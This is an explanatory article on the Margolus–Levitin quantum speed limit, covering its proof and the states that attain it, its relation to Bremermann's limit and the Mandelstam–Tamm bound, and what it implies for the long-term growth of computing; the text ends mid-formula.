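# Physical limits on computation: the Margolus–Levitin bound and the future growth of computing

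## Energy, distinguishable states and the speed of a computer

A computer with one joule of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre, can perform at most about 6×10³³ elementary operations per second, whatever its material or design. This limit follows from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics that relates how fast a physical system can change to how much energy it has. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds, where h is Planck's constant, to reach a state that can be distinguished from its starting state with certainty by a measurement. Counting each such change as one operation gives a maximum of 4E/h operations per second, which is about 6×10³³ for one joule.

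The theorem matters outside physics because people forecast what computers and artificial intelligence will be able to do by extrapolating decades of exponential growth in computing power, sometimes very far into the future. Exponential growth eventually reaches any fixed limit, so how reliable these forecasts are depends on how high the limit is and whether computing reaches a lower one first.

The link between the physics and the computing is simple enough. A bit in a computer's memory is a voltage, or the magnetisation of a patch of metal, or the state of an atom. When a program changes the bit, some piece of matter goes from one physical state to another, and a calculation is a long series of such changes. A limit on how fast matter can change state therefore looks like a limit on how fast it can compute, which is how Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the theorem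 in 2000. (Physicists have since contested the step from "change of state" to "computation".)

### States that a measurement can tell apart

In quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, two states can differ partially, unlike the up and down positions of a light switch. Deciding when a system has changed therefore takes some care.

Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, describes a quantum state as a list of numbers, one for each configuration in which an observer might find the system. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two configurations, 0 and 1, so its state is a pair of numbers. These numbers may be negative or complex, and the squares of their sizes must add up to 1, because each square is the probability of finding that configuration. A qubit in the state (1, 0) always reads as 0, and one in the state (0, 1) always reads as 1. A qubit in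 the state (1/√2, 1/√2) is equally likely to read as 0 or 1. Physicists call such a combination of 0 and 1 a superposition, and they call this one the plus state.

Measuring the minus state, (1/√2, −1/√2), directly gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, just as it does for the plus state. But the Hadamard operation turns the plus state into 0 and the minus state into 1, so applying it before measuring identifies the state correctly every time. The two states are therefore perfectly distinguishable, even though they differ only in the sign of the second number.

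To check whether two states have this property, we multiply their lists entry by entry and add up the products (if the numbers are complex, we first reverse the sign of the imaginary parts in one list). If the sum, called the inner product, is zero, the states are orthogonal. For plus and minus it is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. For the plain 0 and the plus state it is 1/√2, about 0.71. If we read the qubit directly in this case, a result of 1 proves that it was in the plus state, but a result of 0 could have come from either state.

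No measurement can distinguish two quantum states with certainty unless they are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. Watrous's proof starts from the fact that any procedure for telling two states apart consists of quantum operations followed by a reading. Like rotations, quantum operations move states but leave the inner product between any two of them unchanged. If the procedure never errs, the readout bit must end at 0 for one state and at 1 for the other, and those two end states have inner product zero. The starting states must therefore have had inner product zero as well. Conversely, for any two orthogonal states, some measurement separates them without error.

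If the physical states that represent 0 and 1 in a computer's memory were not orthogonal, the memory would sometimes return the wrong bit even with flawless hardware. Flipping a bit reliably therefore requires changing the physical system that stores it to an orthogonal state, which takes time.

### Why energy sets the pace

An atom, like any other confined system, can have only certain definite energies, called its energy levels. The lowest is the ground-state energy. The system is generally in a superposition of several levels, and its average energy is the average of those levels weighted by their probabilities.

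Planck's constant, h, converts these energies into frequencies. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that light of frequency ν comes in packets of energy E = hν. *Kilogram*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, presents this formula alongside Einstein's E = mc². NIST's *Meet the Constants* gives the value of h as exactly 6.62607015×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Because h is so small, one joule corresponds to a frequency of about 1.5×10³³ cycles per second, which is why the limit on computing speed is so high.

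The same conversion governs how a quantum state changes in time. The state can be written as a list with one entry for each energy level. Each entry keeps its size but turns, like the hand of a clock, at a frequency equal to its energy divided by h. All change in an isolated system comes from the entries turning relative to one another. Margolus (2021) points out in *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics* that doubling every energy makes the whole evolution run twice as fast.

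The cesium atom, which is used to define the second, is an example. Its outermost electron can jump between two closely spaced levels, and the gap between them corresponds to a frequency of 9,192,631,770 cycles per second. If the atom starts in an equal superposition of the two levels, with a plus sign between them, their relative phase changes by half a turn in about 54 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The plus has then become a minus, and the atom is in an orthogonal state. With a gap ten times as wide, this would take a tenth of the time. The average energy, counted from the lower level, is half the gap, or 3×10⁻²⁴ joules. For this energy, h/4E is also 54 picoseconds, so the atom changes as fast as the theorem permits. The theorem's proof is needed to show that no other state with the same average energy can reach an orthogonal state faster.

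The clock hands also explain why E counts only energy above the ground state. An atom in a single level has just one hand. As Watrous shows, turning every entry of a state by the same angle changes nothing that a measurement could detect, so the atom goes through no distinguishable change, however high the level. Adding a fixed amount of energy to every level also has no detectable effect, because it speeds up all the hands by the same amount and leaves their relative motion unchanged. If E were not measured from the ground state, choosing a different zero for the energy scale could raise a computer's calculated speed limit.

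The original paper's abstract gives a different number, about 3×10³³ operations per second for each added joule. Both figures are correct. A system that flips back and forth between two orthogonal states can reach 4E/h changes per second, but one that runs through a long sequence of mutually orthogonal states can reach only 2E/h. Lloyd uses the higher rate for simple logical operations such as flipping a bit, and writes it as 2E/πħ, which equals 4E/h because ħ is h divided by 2π.

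### Energy held and energy dissipated

A child at the top of a playground swing's arc might have 120 joules more energy than when the swing hangs still. This energy goes back and forth between height and motion. On each pass, air resistance and friction turn a few joules into waste heat, which a parent replaces with a push. The 120 joules are the energy held, and the few joules lost as heat are the energy dissipated.

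The Margolus–Levitin bound concerns the energy a computer holds rather than the energy it dissipates as heat. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that the energy a fast switch needs to rise above quantum noise does not have to end up as heat. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* makes the same distinction for the energy that corresponds to a rate of computing. In principle, a machine could keep computing indefinitely with the same energy.

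The Margolus–Levitin bound allows at most about 6×10³³ operations per second for each joule a system holds. Many popular accounts get this wrong by confusing joules with watts. A joule is an amount of energy, while a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A laptop that draws 50 watts turns 50 joules of electricity into heat every second, but this figure doesn't measure how much energy the laptop contains. It is therefore wrong to quote the bound per watt. It is also wrong to quote it as a fixed number of operations per joule, because the total depends on how long the energy is held. A joule held for ten seconds allows 6×10³⁴ operations, and a joule held for a year allows about 2×10⁴¹.

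*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) estimates that a modern transistor, the tiny electronic switch in a chip, dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation. A joule of electricity is therefore used up after about 10¹⁶ operations.

The same transistor gives a rough idea of how far today's computers are from the bound. Present chips lose most of the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches, so the stored energy is also somewhere around 10⁻¹⁶ joules. With that much energy, the theorem would permit a flip in about 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ seconds. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study of the standard chip technology, puts the actual switching time nearer 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, which is roughly 60 million times longer. One reason is that a transistor moves many electrons to register a single bit,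 where quantum mechanics would allow one particle to be enough.

### What counts as an operation

An operation here is one elementary logical step. Lloyd's examples are NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0; AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1; and FANOUT, which copies a bit. These three can carry out any calculation on bits if repeated often enough.

A machine's maximum total number of operations per second is the same whether it performs them one after another or many at a time. If it divides its energy E equally among N logic gates (the devices that perform the operations), each gate can perform at most 4E/(Nh) operations per second, so the N gates together can perform at most 4E/h. Parallel hardware may still suit a particular problem better.

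Computer makers and people who write about AI usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation, and it takes many elementary steps. To estimate how many transistors switch per FLOP, Ho and colleagues start with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It needs 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits. They estimate that these contain about 300 transistors, and that perhaps 30 of them switch in any one multiplication. Allowing for control circuitry, they estimate that an ideally efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per 4-bit FLOP.

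Real chips have far more overhead. For Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor with 80 billion transistors, Ho and colleagues calculate about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation completed in a clock cycle, though many of those transistors are idle or serve other purposes. A switching transistor is only a rough proxy for an elementary operation, but the figures suggest that a limit in operations per second shrinks by a factor of roughly 30 to 100,000 when restated in FLOP per second. Comparing the 6×10³³ figure directly with a supercomputer's FLOP rating therefore overstates the remaining room for improvement by that factor.

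### Moore's law, doublings and orders of magnitude

Strictly, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described the trend in 1965. The name is also used loosely for the growth of computing power in general. Lloyd uses it this way, to mean that the amount of information computers can process and the speed at which they process it both double every two years. He calls it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and no physical law requires it to continue.

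The two senses can diverge because different measures of progress grow at different rates. Ho and colleagues cite Koomey's law, a related trend in the number of floating-point operations per joule dissipated. That number doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since. When a forecast mentions only "Moore's law", the term may refer to any of these quantities, and the choice makes a large difference over long periods.

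People usually state physical limits in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and growth trends in doublings. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude, so one order of magnitude takes about 3.3 doublings. The time a trend needs to close a gap is therefore the number of orders of magnitude times 3.3 times the doubling time. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings, which would take about 80 years at one doubling every two years, or 108 years at one every 2.7 years.

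A rough estimate of a limit is enough to project when computers would reach it. If performance doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the limit moves that date by less than seven years. The factor of two between 6×10³³ and 3×10³³ moves it by two years.

### Speed, memory, signalling and waste heat

Besides speed, physics limits a computer's memory, signalling and removal of waste heat, and Sandberg's survey of very large computers covers all four. Memory is limited because a finite amount of matter and energy in a finite space has a finite number of distinguishable states, and so can store only a finite number of bits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which, Ho and colleagues note, covers only 16 centimetres in one cycle of the H100's clock, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The parts of a fast machine therefore have to be close together, or some will sit idle until signals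 arrive. A computer also has to get rid of heat as fast as it produces it, and erasing information always produces at least a minimum amount (the Landauer limit). The limits on signalling and heat conflict, because making a computer more compact shortens its signal delays but makes it harder to cool.

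## The Margolus–Levitin theorem and its proof

The Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to an isolated quantum system whose Hamiltonian does not change in time. The Hamiltonian is the mathematical object that describes a system's energy and determines how its state changes. If the system has average energy E above its lowest level, it takes at least h/(4E) to reach a state orthogonal to its starting state. Margolus and Levitin also assume that the energy levels are separate values rather than a continuous range, as they are in a system confined to a finite space.

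Physicists already had a limit of this kind, the Mandelstam–Tamm bound of 1945, which uses the spread in a system's energy instead of the average. But the spread can be enormous while the average stays small. Deffner and Campbell (2017) explain in *Quantum speed limits* that the older bound therefore left open whether a system with little energy could change arbitrarily fast. Margolus and Levitin showed that it cannot, and their proof takes less than a page. A later paper, *Elementary proof of the bound on the speed of quantum evolution*, calls the proof "surprisingly elementary".

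### The proof, line by line

**Expand the state in energy levels.** Call the energy levels E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, and set the lowest, E₀, to zero, so that none of them is negative. The system has probability pₙ of being in level n. The probabilities add up to 1, and the average energy is

E = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + …

After a time t, the entry for level n has turned through an angle Eₙt/ħ, where ħ is h/2π. The entries keep their sizes, so the probabilities and E stay the same.

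**Write down the overlap.** The overlap S(t) is the inner product of the state at time t with the starting state. It equals 1 at the start, and it is zero when the two states are orthogonal. In the sum, each entry is multiplied by its own earlier value, which leaves a number of size pₙ that has turned through Eₙt/ħ:

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

Each term is like an arrow of length pₙ. At the start, all the arrows point to the right, and their lengths add up to 1. Each arrow then turns clockwise at the rate Eₙ/ħ, except the arrow for the lowest level, which does not turn. The horizontal part of their sum is Re S = Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), and the vertical part is Im S = −Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). The system reaches an orthogonal state when both parts are zero.

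Exactly when that first happens depends on every energy level and every probability. To get a limit that depends only on the average energy, Margolus and Levitin replace the cosine with a simpler function that is never larger.

**Apply a trigonometric inequality.** For every x from zero upwards,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

To check this, let f(x) be the left side minus the right side. It is zero at x = 0 and x = π. Its slope is 2cos(x/2) × [(2/π)cos(x/2) − sin(x/2)], which is positive at first and then negative between 0 and π. So f rises from zero and returns to zero without going below it. Between π and 2π the slope is positive, and f climbs to 4. The same curve then repeats over each interval of 2π, 4 units higher each time, so f never becomes negative.

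Each term on the right-hand side becomes simple when averaged over the levels. The average of x gives the average energy, and the average of sin x gives the vertical part of S, which is zero when the states are orthogonal.

**Average over the levels.** Put x = Eₙt/ħ for each level, multiply by pₙ and add everything up. The result is

Re S ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ) + (2/π) Im S

The individual levels have dropped out, apart from their effect on S. The last term has a plus sign because Im S is minus the average of the sines.

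**Set S to zero.** At the moment of orthogonality, Re S and Im S are both zero, which leaves

0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ = 1 − 4Et/h

and therefore t ≥ h/4E.

The argument also covers states that are almost orthogonal, since Re S and Im S are then both small. If the overlap only has to fall to 0.01 instead of zero, the minimum time falls by less than 2 per cent, so accepting a tiny chance of confusing two states barely speeds up a machine.

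For larger overlaps, this argument no longer gives the best possible limit. According to Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, Giovannetti and colleagues proposed the right formula on numerical evidence shortly after the theorem appeared, but a complete proof took another two decades. The formula allows much shorter times for partial changes. If the system only has to reach a state in which a test for the original state would succeed half the time, the minimum is a little over a quarter of h/4E. The fastest state for this purpose is an unequal superposition, with a probability of about 83 per cent of being in the lower level.

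### Where the assumptions enter

The inequality fails for negative x. At x = −0.1, for example, the left side is 0.995 and the right side is 1.127. The proof therefore needs every Eₙ to be zero or more, which is why E is measured from the lowest level. *Complexity is Simple* (2017) writes the energies explicitly as Eₙ − E₀ throughout the proof. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, instead shift the energy scale at the start so that the ground state has energy zero. They mention the hydrogen atom, whose lowest level is negative on the usual scale.

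The zero point can be the lowest level that the system has any chance of occupying. Margolus and Levitin allow for this in a footnote, and Sönnerborn builds it into the theorem. For example, an atom that is certain to be in one excited level never changes. If E is measured from the true ground state, the bound gives only a finite minimum time for this atom, which is correct but useless. When E is measured from the lowest occupied level instead, it is zero, and the bound correctly gives an infinite minimum time.

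The requirement that the Hamiltonian stay constant matters more. In the proof, each arrow turns at a fixed speed, which is true only if the energy levels and the forces behind them do not change. Hörnedal and Sönnerborn (2023), in *Closed systems refuting quantum-speed-limit hypotheses*, show that the theorem fails without this condition. For any average energy E and any proposed minimum time proportional to 1/E, they construct a system with a changing Hamiltonian that takes less time.

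Their example resembles a tiny magnet in a strong magnetic field. The magnet points almost along the field, so it has little energy above its ground state. When the field turns, the magnet turns with it and keeps the same small energy. A stronger field lets the magnet follow faster. The system has two levels, its average energy above the ground state is E, and θ is the angle between its state and the ground state on the Bloch sphere. It reaches an orthogonal state in a time (h/4E) tan(θ/2), where h/4E is the Margolus–Levitin time. At 10 degrees, this is about 9 per cent of the Margolus–Levitin time. The gap between the two levels then has to be about 130 times E, but the average energy stays small because the system is so rarely in the upper level.

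A system that is not isolated can also beat the bound. *Geometric derivation of the quantum speed limit* (2010) gives an example in which the system interacts strongly with an environment that has more energy than it does, though the paper notes that such an arrangement may be very hard to build. In both cases, something outside the system helps drive its evolution. Including the field's source or the environment gives an isolated system with a constant Hamiltonian, and the theorem applies to its total energy. Anyone who applies the bound to a computer therefore has to include the energy of whatever drives the computer.

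### The state that attains the bound

A lower bound on a time could be too generous, in the sense that no real system ever gets near it. Margolus and Levitin show that this one is exact. Their example is the kind of state that the cesium atom started in, an equal superposition of two levels, here with energies 0 and 2E:

(|0⟩ + |2E⟩)/√2

(The brackets are the standard notation for quantum states.) S(t) is now a sum of two arrows, each of length one half, and only the one for energy 2E turns. After h/4E seconds it has made exactly half a turn, so the two arrows cancel, and the state has become

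(|0⟩ − |2E⟩)/√2

which is orthogonal to the first. After another h/4E seconds the moving arrow has completed its turn, and the system is back where it began. It will go on swinging between these two states for as long as it remains isolated, and it will never reach a third state orthogonal to both.

Lloyd turns this example into a logic gate. He takes a qubit whose two energy levels are the plus and minus states, and stores the bit in the states 0 and 1, each of which is an equal superposition of the two levels. If the qubit is left alone for a time h/4E, a 0 becomes a 1 and a 1 becomes a 0, which is the NOT operation.

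No other kind of superposition attains the bound. Levitin and Toffoli prove this by showing that the inequality in the proof becomes an equality only at x = 0 and x = π. Every arrow must therefore have made either no turn or exactly half a turn by time h/4E. Only the energies 0 and 2E meet this condition, and the arrows cancel only if the two energies have equal probabilities. A system without a level at exactly 2E can still come close to the bound if it has one nearby. Margolus and Levitin expect any ordinary macroscopic object to come close, because its energy levels are so densely packed.

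The proof above assumes the system is in one definite quantum state. Often the state is uncertain, and physicists then use a mixed state, a list of possible states with a probability for each. Sönnerborn shows that the bound also holds for mixed states and that some attain it. Levitin and Toffoli had concluded that none could, but their argument assumed that only one state has the lowest energy. Suppose an atom swings between two levels at the maximum speed, while a particle beside it points in an unknown direction that doesn't affect the energy. The pair is in a mixed state but still reaches an orthogonal state in h/4E seconds.

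### Long sequences of states

A system that only swings between two states can flip a bit, but a long calculation has to pass through many different states, and it cannot do so at the same pace. Two energy levels provide only two mutually orthogonal states, so a system needs at least N levels to pass through N such states. Some of these levels have to be fairly high, which requires more energy.

Margolus and Levitin calculate the energy needed by a system that runs through N orthogonal states at equal intervals and then starts again. If the whole cycle takes time T, every arrow must return to its starting position after T, so each must make a whole number of turns in that time. The possible energies are therefore 0, h/T, 2h/T, 3h/T and so on, evenly spaced like the levels of a vibrating spring.

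With N = 4, the system can use the first four levels with a probability of one quarter each. After a quarter of the cycle, the four arrows have made 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of a turn, so they point in four directions at right angles and cancel. After half the cycle, two point right and two point left, and they cancel again. After three quarters, they point in the same four directions as at one quarter and cancel, and after the full cycle they all line up. Whether two states are orthogonal depends only on the time between them, so any two of the four states, spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, are orthogonal.

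The same pattern works for any N. Requiring all the states to be orthogonal gives N equations for N unknown probabilities, and the only solution is that each probability equals 1/N. A level N places higher makes exactly one extra turn in each step, so its arrow ends every step pointing in the same direction as the lower level's. Higher levels could therefore replace some of the first N, but this would increase the energy without any benefit.

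The cheapest choice is therefore the first N levels with equal probabilities, and their average energy is half the highest, or (N − 1)h/2T. A system with average energy E thus needs a cycle of at least (N − 1)h/2E seconds. Since the cycle has N steps, the time per step is at least

((N − 1)/N) × h/2E

For N = 2 this is h/4E, the original theorem. As N grows, it approaches h/2E, which is twice as long.

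| Orthogonal states in the cycle | Minimum time per step | Maximum steps per second for one joule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | h/4E | 6.04×10³³ |
| 3 | h/3E | 4.53×10³³ |
| 4 | 3h/8E | 4.02×10³³ |
| 10 | 9h/20E | 3.35×10³³ |
| 100 | 99h/200E | 3.05×10³³ |
| Very many | h/2E | 3.02×10³³ |

The factor (N − 1)/N arises because N evenly spaced levels have N − 1 gaps between them, while a cycle of N states has N steps, including the one back to the start. The factor is 1/2 for two levels and 999/1000 for a thousand, by which point the advantage has almost disappeared.

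Real machines do not have evenly spaced energy levels or run in perfect cycles. For uneven levels, Margolus and Levitin describe a superposition that any ordinary macroscopic system can have in principle. Each level has a probability proportional to the gap between it and the next level up, so equal ranges of energy have equal total probability. The average energy is then about half the highest, as with evenly spaced levels, and the system passes through a long series of nearly orthogonal states at intervals of h/2E. The approximation errors vanish as the number of levels grows. The rate of 2E/h is therefore attainable in principle, although the resulting series of states is not guaranteed to compute anything useful.

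Margolus later extended the formula to any stretch of a longer evolution, whether or not the system ever returns to its starting point. N is then the number of orthogonal states in that stretch, and the formula limits the average time between them. He also asked whether a system could do better by making some steps shorter than others. In a computer search over 12,000 random sets of intervals, uneven steps always required more energy than even ones. He based the extension partly on such searches and partly on a general argument that a stretch of evolution requires the least energy if the rest of the evolution completes a regular cycle.

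### Why published figures differ by a factor of two

The first and last rows of the table show the two figures in use. Margolus and Levitin give the lower one because they consider a computer that keeps passing through new states. Lloyd uses the higher one for simple operations and adds that more complicated operations, which cycle through more quantum states, run half as fast. Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, also uses the higher figure and treats it as the limit for any computer.

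The choice depends on whether one counts flips of individual bits or changes in the state of the whole machine. Suppose two gates hold half a joule each, and each flips its own bit as fast as the theorem permits, 3×10³³ times per second. Together they make 6×10³³ flips per second. But if they flip at the same moments, the pair alternates between 00 and 11, and its joint state changes only 3×10³³ times per second.

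The lower figure, 2E/h new states per second, is the natural limit for a computer as a whole. A deterministic machine that returned to an earlier overall state would repeat the same steps forever, so a long calculation must keep reaching new states. The higher figure suits a count of elementary operations, in which many gates may act at once and each flip counts separately.

Margolus and Levitin illustrate the lower rate with a lattice gas, a simplified model in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid. Each particle has energy δE and hops once per time step δT. A hop can change at most two points, the one the particle leaves and the one it enters. A gas with total energy E contains E/δE particles, so at most 2E/δE points change in each step. If quantum mechanics requires δE × δT to be at least h, then no more than 2E/h points can change per second. The model is mostly classical,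 but it gives the same answer as the full calculation.

### Dividing the energy among parts

Splitting a machine's energy among many gates leaves its maximum total rate unchanged if the gates do not interact. Each gate's maximum rate is the same fixed multiple of its average energy, and the gates' average energies add up to that of the whole machine, so their maximum rates add up to the machine's maximum rate.

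Because the limit is proportional to energy, the maximum total rate of operations is the same however a fixed amount of energy is divided among gates. Engineers can therefore choose between fast serial machines and slow parallel ones on other grounds. If the limit grew with the square of the energy, the best design would put all of it into a single gate, and if it grew with the square root, the best design would spread it as thinly as possible. Lloyd points out that the energy spread scales differently from the average energy, since N similar gates working independently have N times the average energy of one gate but only about √N times its spread.

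Margolus and Levitin make the same point about long sequences. Their superposition works for a collection of separate systems as well as for a single one, so the collection can pass through orthogonal states at the sum of its members' maximum rates. They can also state their result per added joule because the limit is proportional to energy. Each extra joule raises the limit by 3×10³³ states per second, however much energy the computer already has.

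### Why a moving computer gains nothing

Energy depends on the observer. Someone on the ground measures more energy for a computer on a fast spacecraft than someone on board does, because the ground measurement includes the computer's kinetic energy. If all of this energy counted towards the limit, a computer could raise its maximum computing speed by flying faster.

Margolus and Levitin use the example of a single atom in one exact energy level. At rest, the atom never reaches an orthogonal state. To an observer moving past, it is first in one place and then in another, and these positions are orthogonal states. This series of states reflects only the observer's motion, and no calculation could use it. They therefore count only the states that a system passes through in its rest frame, where its total momentum is zero.

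In the rest frame, a system with total energy Eᵣ can pass through at most 2Eᵣtᵣ/h orthogonal states in a time tᵣ. An observer who sees it move a distance x in a time t, with energy E and momentum p, can calculate the same limit as

(2/h)(Et − px)

The second term removes one state for every distance h/2p that the system travels. In special relativity, Et − px has the same value for every observer moving at constant velocity, so they all agree on the number of useful states.

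For an observer on Earth, a computer passing at 60 per cent of the speed of light has 1.25 times its rest-frame energy, and its calculation takes 1.25 times as long because moving clocks run slow. The product Et is therefore about 1.56 times its rest-frame value. Subtracting px, which is about 0.56 times that value, removes exactly the excess, so the number of states allowed is the same as in the rest frame. Measured by clocks on Earth, the maximum rate at which the computer passes through states is 20 per cent lower than if it stood still.

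Margolus's later paper explains where the extra states come from. Energy limits how many orthogonal states a system can pass through in a given time, and by the same mathematics, momentum limits how many it can pass through as it shifts a given distance. The energy used for the shift is the system's speed multiplied by its momentum. In the example, the total energy is 1.25 times the rest-frame energy. The shift uses 0.45 times the rest-frame energy, which leaves 0.8 for changes inside the computer.

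The rest-frame energy still includes every form of energy inside the machine, even the energy of its mass, E = mc². Lloyd counts all of it when he calculates the limit for a one-kilogram computer, even though an ordinary computer uses almost none of it for logic.

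## Other quantum speed limits and what has been measured

### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on computing speed in 1962, 36 years before Margolus and Levitin published their theorem. Under this limit, a machine can process at most c²/h bits per second per kilogram, or about 1.36×10⁵⁰. Cryptographers have used the figure to choose keys long enough that no machine could find them by trying every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and testing one key per operation, would take about two minutes to test all 256-bit keys and nearly 10⁷² years to test all 512-bit keys.

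Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc², which gives the total energy of a mass m, with the time–energy uncertainty relation, roughly ΔE × Δt ≥ h. He took the relation to mean that an observer needs at least h/ΔE seconds to tell apart two energies that differ by ΔE. If a machine represents its bits by energies, an observer could therefore resolve steps of 6.6×10⁻³⁴ joules in one second. The energy mc² contains mc²/h such steps, so counting one bit per step gives a limit of mc²/h bits per second.

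The second formula is the weak point. Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues (2026), in *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty*, distinguish two well-defined kinds of uncertainty for position and momentum. Measuring one quantity disturbs the other, and no way of preparing a particle gives both precise values at once. Both kinds concern properties of the particle, but time is generally read from an outside clock and is not a property of the particle, so the proof for position and momentum doesn't apply to it.

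Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had already objected in 1961 that the relation does not connect the duration of a measurement with the energy it transfers to the system, as Deffner and Campbell explain. An observer who knows a system's Hamiltonian can in principle measure its energy both quickly and precisely. The energy spread instead limits how fast the system itself changes.

Bremermann's number was still close to the modern one. With E = mc², it is a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin rate of 4E/h. The similarity is unsurprising, since any rate built only from an energy and Planck's constant must be E/h times some numerical factor. But that factor matters for a strict upper limit, and the two-level state that attains the minimum time h/4E flips four times as fast as Bremermann's formula allows.

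### The Mandelstam–Tamm bound

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm gave the time–energy relation a sound meaning in 1945. They proved that an isolated system needs at least h/(4ΔE) seconds to reach an orthogonal state, where ΔE is the standard deviation of its energy.

Their argument starts from the general uncertainty relation, which holds for any two measurable quantities. If one of them is energy, the relation limits how fast the average of the other, A, can change: no faster than 2ΔE/ħ times the spread of A. Now let A be a yes-or-no test of whether the system is still in its starting state, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its average is the probability P of a yes, and its spread is √(P(1 − P)). This gives

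|dP/dt| ≤ (2ΔE/ħ) √(P(1 − P))

The formula is simpler if P is written as cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the current state and the starting one. It then means that θ cannot grow faster than ΔE/ħ. The angle is zero at the start and π/2 when the states are orthogonal, so reaching an orthogonal state takes at least πħ/(2ΔE), or h/(4ΔE).

On its own, this bound does not limit how fast a computer can run with a given average energy. A system with a 99 per cent chance of being in its ground state and a 1 per cent chance of having 100 joules has an average energy of 1 joule but a spread of almost 10 joules. If it instead has a one-in-a-million chance of having a million joules, the average is still 1 joule but the spread is about 1,000 joules. Since the spread can grow without limit while the average stays the same, the minimum time the bound allows can shrink towards zero.

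Such lopsided states do not change that fast. Smolić (2026), in *Spectral measures and sharpness of quantum speed limits*, shows that a system with more than half of its probability in one energy level never reaches an orthogonal state. In the picture of turning arrows from the proof of the Margolus–Levitin theorem, one arrow is longer than all the others put together, so they can never cancel it. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound is true for these states, but it does not account for this restriction.

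### The larger of the two times

Both bounds apply to every isolated system with a constant Hamiltonian, so the minimum time is at least the larger of h/4E and h/4ΔE. Levitin and Toffoli found that only the equal superposition of two levels, the state that attains the Margolus–Levitin bound, reaches this combined limit. Its ΔE equals its E, so the two times coincide. If ΔE and E differ, no state reaches the combined limit, but some come arbitrarily close. Before this result, physicists had assumed for some years that systems could reach it.

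They proved this by constructing such states. When the spread is larger than the average, they start with the equal superposition and add a tiny chance of a very high energy. For example, the ground state can have probability one half, a level at 201ε about two chances in 100,000, and a level at ε the rest. When the arrow for ε has made half a turn, the arrow for 201ε has made 100 and a half turns, so the two point the same way and together cancel the ground-state arrow. The rare high level raises the spread to about twice the average energy, yet the system takes only 0.75 per cent longer than h/4E.

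When the energy spread ΔE is smaller than the average energy E, Levitin and Toffoli put nearly all the probability in two levels well above the ground state, in almost equal parts, and leave a trace in the ground state. Without that trace, E would have to be counted from the lower of the two occupied levels, and the two bounds would agree again. With it, the system takes a time close to h/4ΔE to reach an orthogonal state, and the extra average energy does not shorten that time.

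This second case matters for computers because most of an ordinary object's energy is in its rest mass, which is almost the same in every state the object is likely to occupy. Rest mass therefore adds enormously to E but hardly at all to ΔE. To use that energy to compute faster, a machine would have to pass through superpositions of states with widely different energies.

Smolić has extended the uniqueness result to systems whose energies are not limited to separate levels. Several earlier proofs left out even the hydrogen atom, because its electron can have any energy in a continuous range once it escapes. Smolić proves that attaining either bound requires exactly two sharp, equally likely energies. States with a continuous spread of energies can still get arbitrarily close to the bounds, but some never become fully distinguishable from their starting state. For example, a free particle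 that starts as a bell-shaped wave spreads out forever, and its overlap with the starting state approaches zero without reaching it.

### Partial changes

An ordinary bit has to flip completely, but quantum computers also use operations that change a state only partly. The Hadamard operation, for instance, turns 0 into the plus state, which would still be measured as 0 half the time. The Mandelstam–Tamm argument covers these partial changes, which require a smaller angle between the initial and final states. For the Hadamard example, the angle is π/4, so the minimum time is half the h/4ΔE for a complete flip.

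In *Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit for an arbitrary fidelity*, Hörnedal and Sönnerborn (2023) proved the corresponding formula for average energy, which had long lacked a proof. In *Note on the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit for arbitrary fidelity*, Andrzejewski, Bolonek-Lasoń and Kosiński (2023) then gave a proof that needs only basic calculus.

Hörnedal and Sönnerborn also correct a mistake in quite a few papers, which replace ΔE with E in the Mandelstam–Tamm formula for partial changes. For a half-change, the mistaken formula gives a minimum time of h/8E, almost twice the true minimum, so it rules out evolutions that are possible.

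A system that changes completely can attain both the Mandelstam–Tamm bound, which depends on energy spread, and the Margolus–Levitin bound, which depends on average energy. If it attains the Margolus–Levitin bound, it must also attain the other. No system can attain both for a partial change, because a state that attains the Mandelstam–Tamm bound follows the shortest path between the initial and final states, while one that attains the Margolus–Levitin bound follows a curved path.

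### A limit from the highest level

A machine whose energy levels stop at some maximum is subject to another limit. Ness, Alberti and Sagi (2022), in *Quantum Speed Limit for States with a Bounded Energy Spectrum*, prove that it needs at least

h/4(E_max − E)

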